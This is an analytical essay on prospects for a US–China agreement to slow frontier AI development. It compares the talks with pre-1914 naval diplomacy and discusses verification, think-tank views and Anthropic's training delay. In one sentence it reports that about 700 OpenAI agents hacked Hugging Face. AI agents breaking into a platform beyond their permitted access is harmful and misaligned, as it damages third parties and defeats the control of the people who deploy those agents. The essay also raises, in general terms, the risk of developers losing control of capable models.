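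The greatest difference from 1912 is that neither Washington nor Beijing is asking for a limit. Britain wanted fewer German ships badly enough to send a minister to Berlin, so Bethmann could demand something in return. In 2026 the calls for a slowdown came mainly from researchers and the heads of AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and argued that it would require cooperation between the United States and China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

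Each government suspected that warnings about AI's dangers would help the other. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to give the United States the advantage.

### Who could block or bypass a deal

Trump could block a limit by himself, and he has less need than Bethmann did to win over a rival such as Tirpitz. Bessent leads the talks, but the Commerce Department controls chip exports, and Bessent has acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions. In November he played down those differences, saying everyone in the administration was committed to following the president's instructions. If Trump changed his mind, he could probably get both Treasury and Commerce to follow.

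A lasting agreement would be harder to reach. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. The president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but Beijing would have to consider that a successor could abandon it. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two governments reach agreement in 2029, when a new American president takes office.

Outsiders can see much less of how China makes its decisions. The foreign ministry speaks publicly for the dialogue, while the commerce ministry reported on the first session. In September American security agencies said that Chinese companies had probably copied American models with "Chinese government awareness", which Beijing denied. If the agencies were right, the Chinese government knows what its developers are doing and could presumably restrain them. If they were wrong, it might need better monitoring before it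 could promise a foreign government anything on the companies' behalf.

Companies could weaken an agreement without openly opposing it. The proposed channel depends on them, because a serious incident may begin inside a laboratory whose managers learn of it before any official does. In July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies. He expected them to keep seeking an advantage whatever their governments agreed.

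Brookings lists several questions that the dialogue would have to settle, including how to treat open-source models and whether China should have access to American models. Either kind of model could help a Chinese developer get around a limit on training. The developer could download an open model trained above the limit in a third country, or distil an American model that it was allowed to use.

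### Arguments over how far to go

Those who want talks without binding limits point to countries' incentives to compete. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that countries will not give up AI capabilities while their adversaries are developing them. He thought continuous communication would be more useful than global bans or pauses. Carnegie also considers a grand bargain to end the competition unrealistic and undesirable. On this view, talks let Washington reduce the danger of misunderstanding without giving up its lead or the export controls that protect it.

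This argument is persuasive for accidents that one government might mistake for an attack. It is weaker if the main danger is that a developer loses control of a very capable model, because a quick warning would not make the model controllable.

Some researchers at Brookings favour starting with modest technical exchanges. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggests sharing limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposes narrower work on safety tests, shared terms, joint exercises and incident reports. Her colleague Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up an alert system without first trusting each other, as long as they admit that both are vulnerable.

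Such exchanges would be useful whether or not the governments agreed on a limit, and a limit would need some of the same groundwork. The two countries could hardly cap training before agreeing on how to count FLOP and when to treat several runs as one. But the exchange of naval information that Grey proposed in 1909 never began. Modest projects are easy to postpone unless someone sets a date and names the officials responsible.

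The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, is guardedly hopeful. The full title of its *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that nobody should count them out either. This view has some support, since Trump and the Chinese leadership had both criticised restricting AI development, yet by the end of September they had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. A serious accident might change their minds further, but it might also make them more suspicious of each other, particularly if one government thought the other had caused it.

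Supporters of a negotiated halt believe the smaller measures leave the main danger in place. They argue that if nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than humans, both countries lose no matter which builds it first, so a lead of a few months is worth little. They want Washington and Beijing to act together because the two control most of the computing power that a rival project would need. The 2025 draft treaty shows that such an agreement can be written in detail.

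The argument for a halt depends heavily on its first step, the claim that governments may be unable to control their own AI. A government that expects to control its own AI but fears its rival's will see a halt as giving up an advantage. Trump publicly rejects the warnings of catastrophe. Xi has endorsed human control, but he has not said that China would stop training more capable models to preserve it. Better verification would make a halt safer to accept, but it would not persuade either president that a halt was necessary.

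### Anthropic's delay

The clearest act of restraint in late 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and planned, as an experiment, to wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI.

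Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the effect a few days later in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. They estimated that the delay in training postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waited. The small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic's competitors could keep training and its own researchers could keep looking for better methods.

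The estimate measures only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic used them to fix a security weakness or learn how to supervise the next model. The delay also shows that a leading laboratory can postpone a major training run for safety reasons without a government order.

The delay does less as a step towards a bilateral limit. Unlike Churchill's naval holiday, it did not depend on a rival doing the same, and Anthropic bears most of the burden. If OpenAI and Google carry on, the American lead over China hardly changes, and Beijing has little reason to respond.

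Chinese officials also could not easily confirm the delay, because satellite images would not show whether Anthropic's chips were being used to train a new model or for the smaller-scale research that Amodei said would continue.
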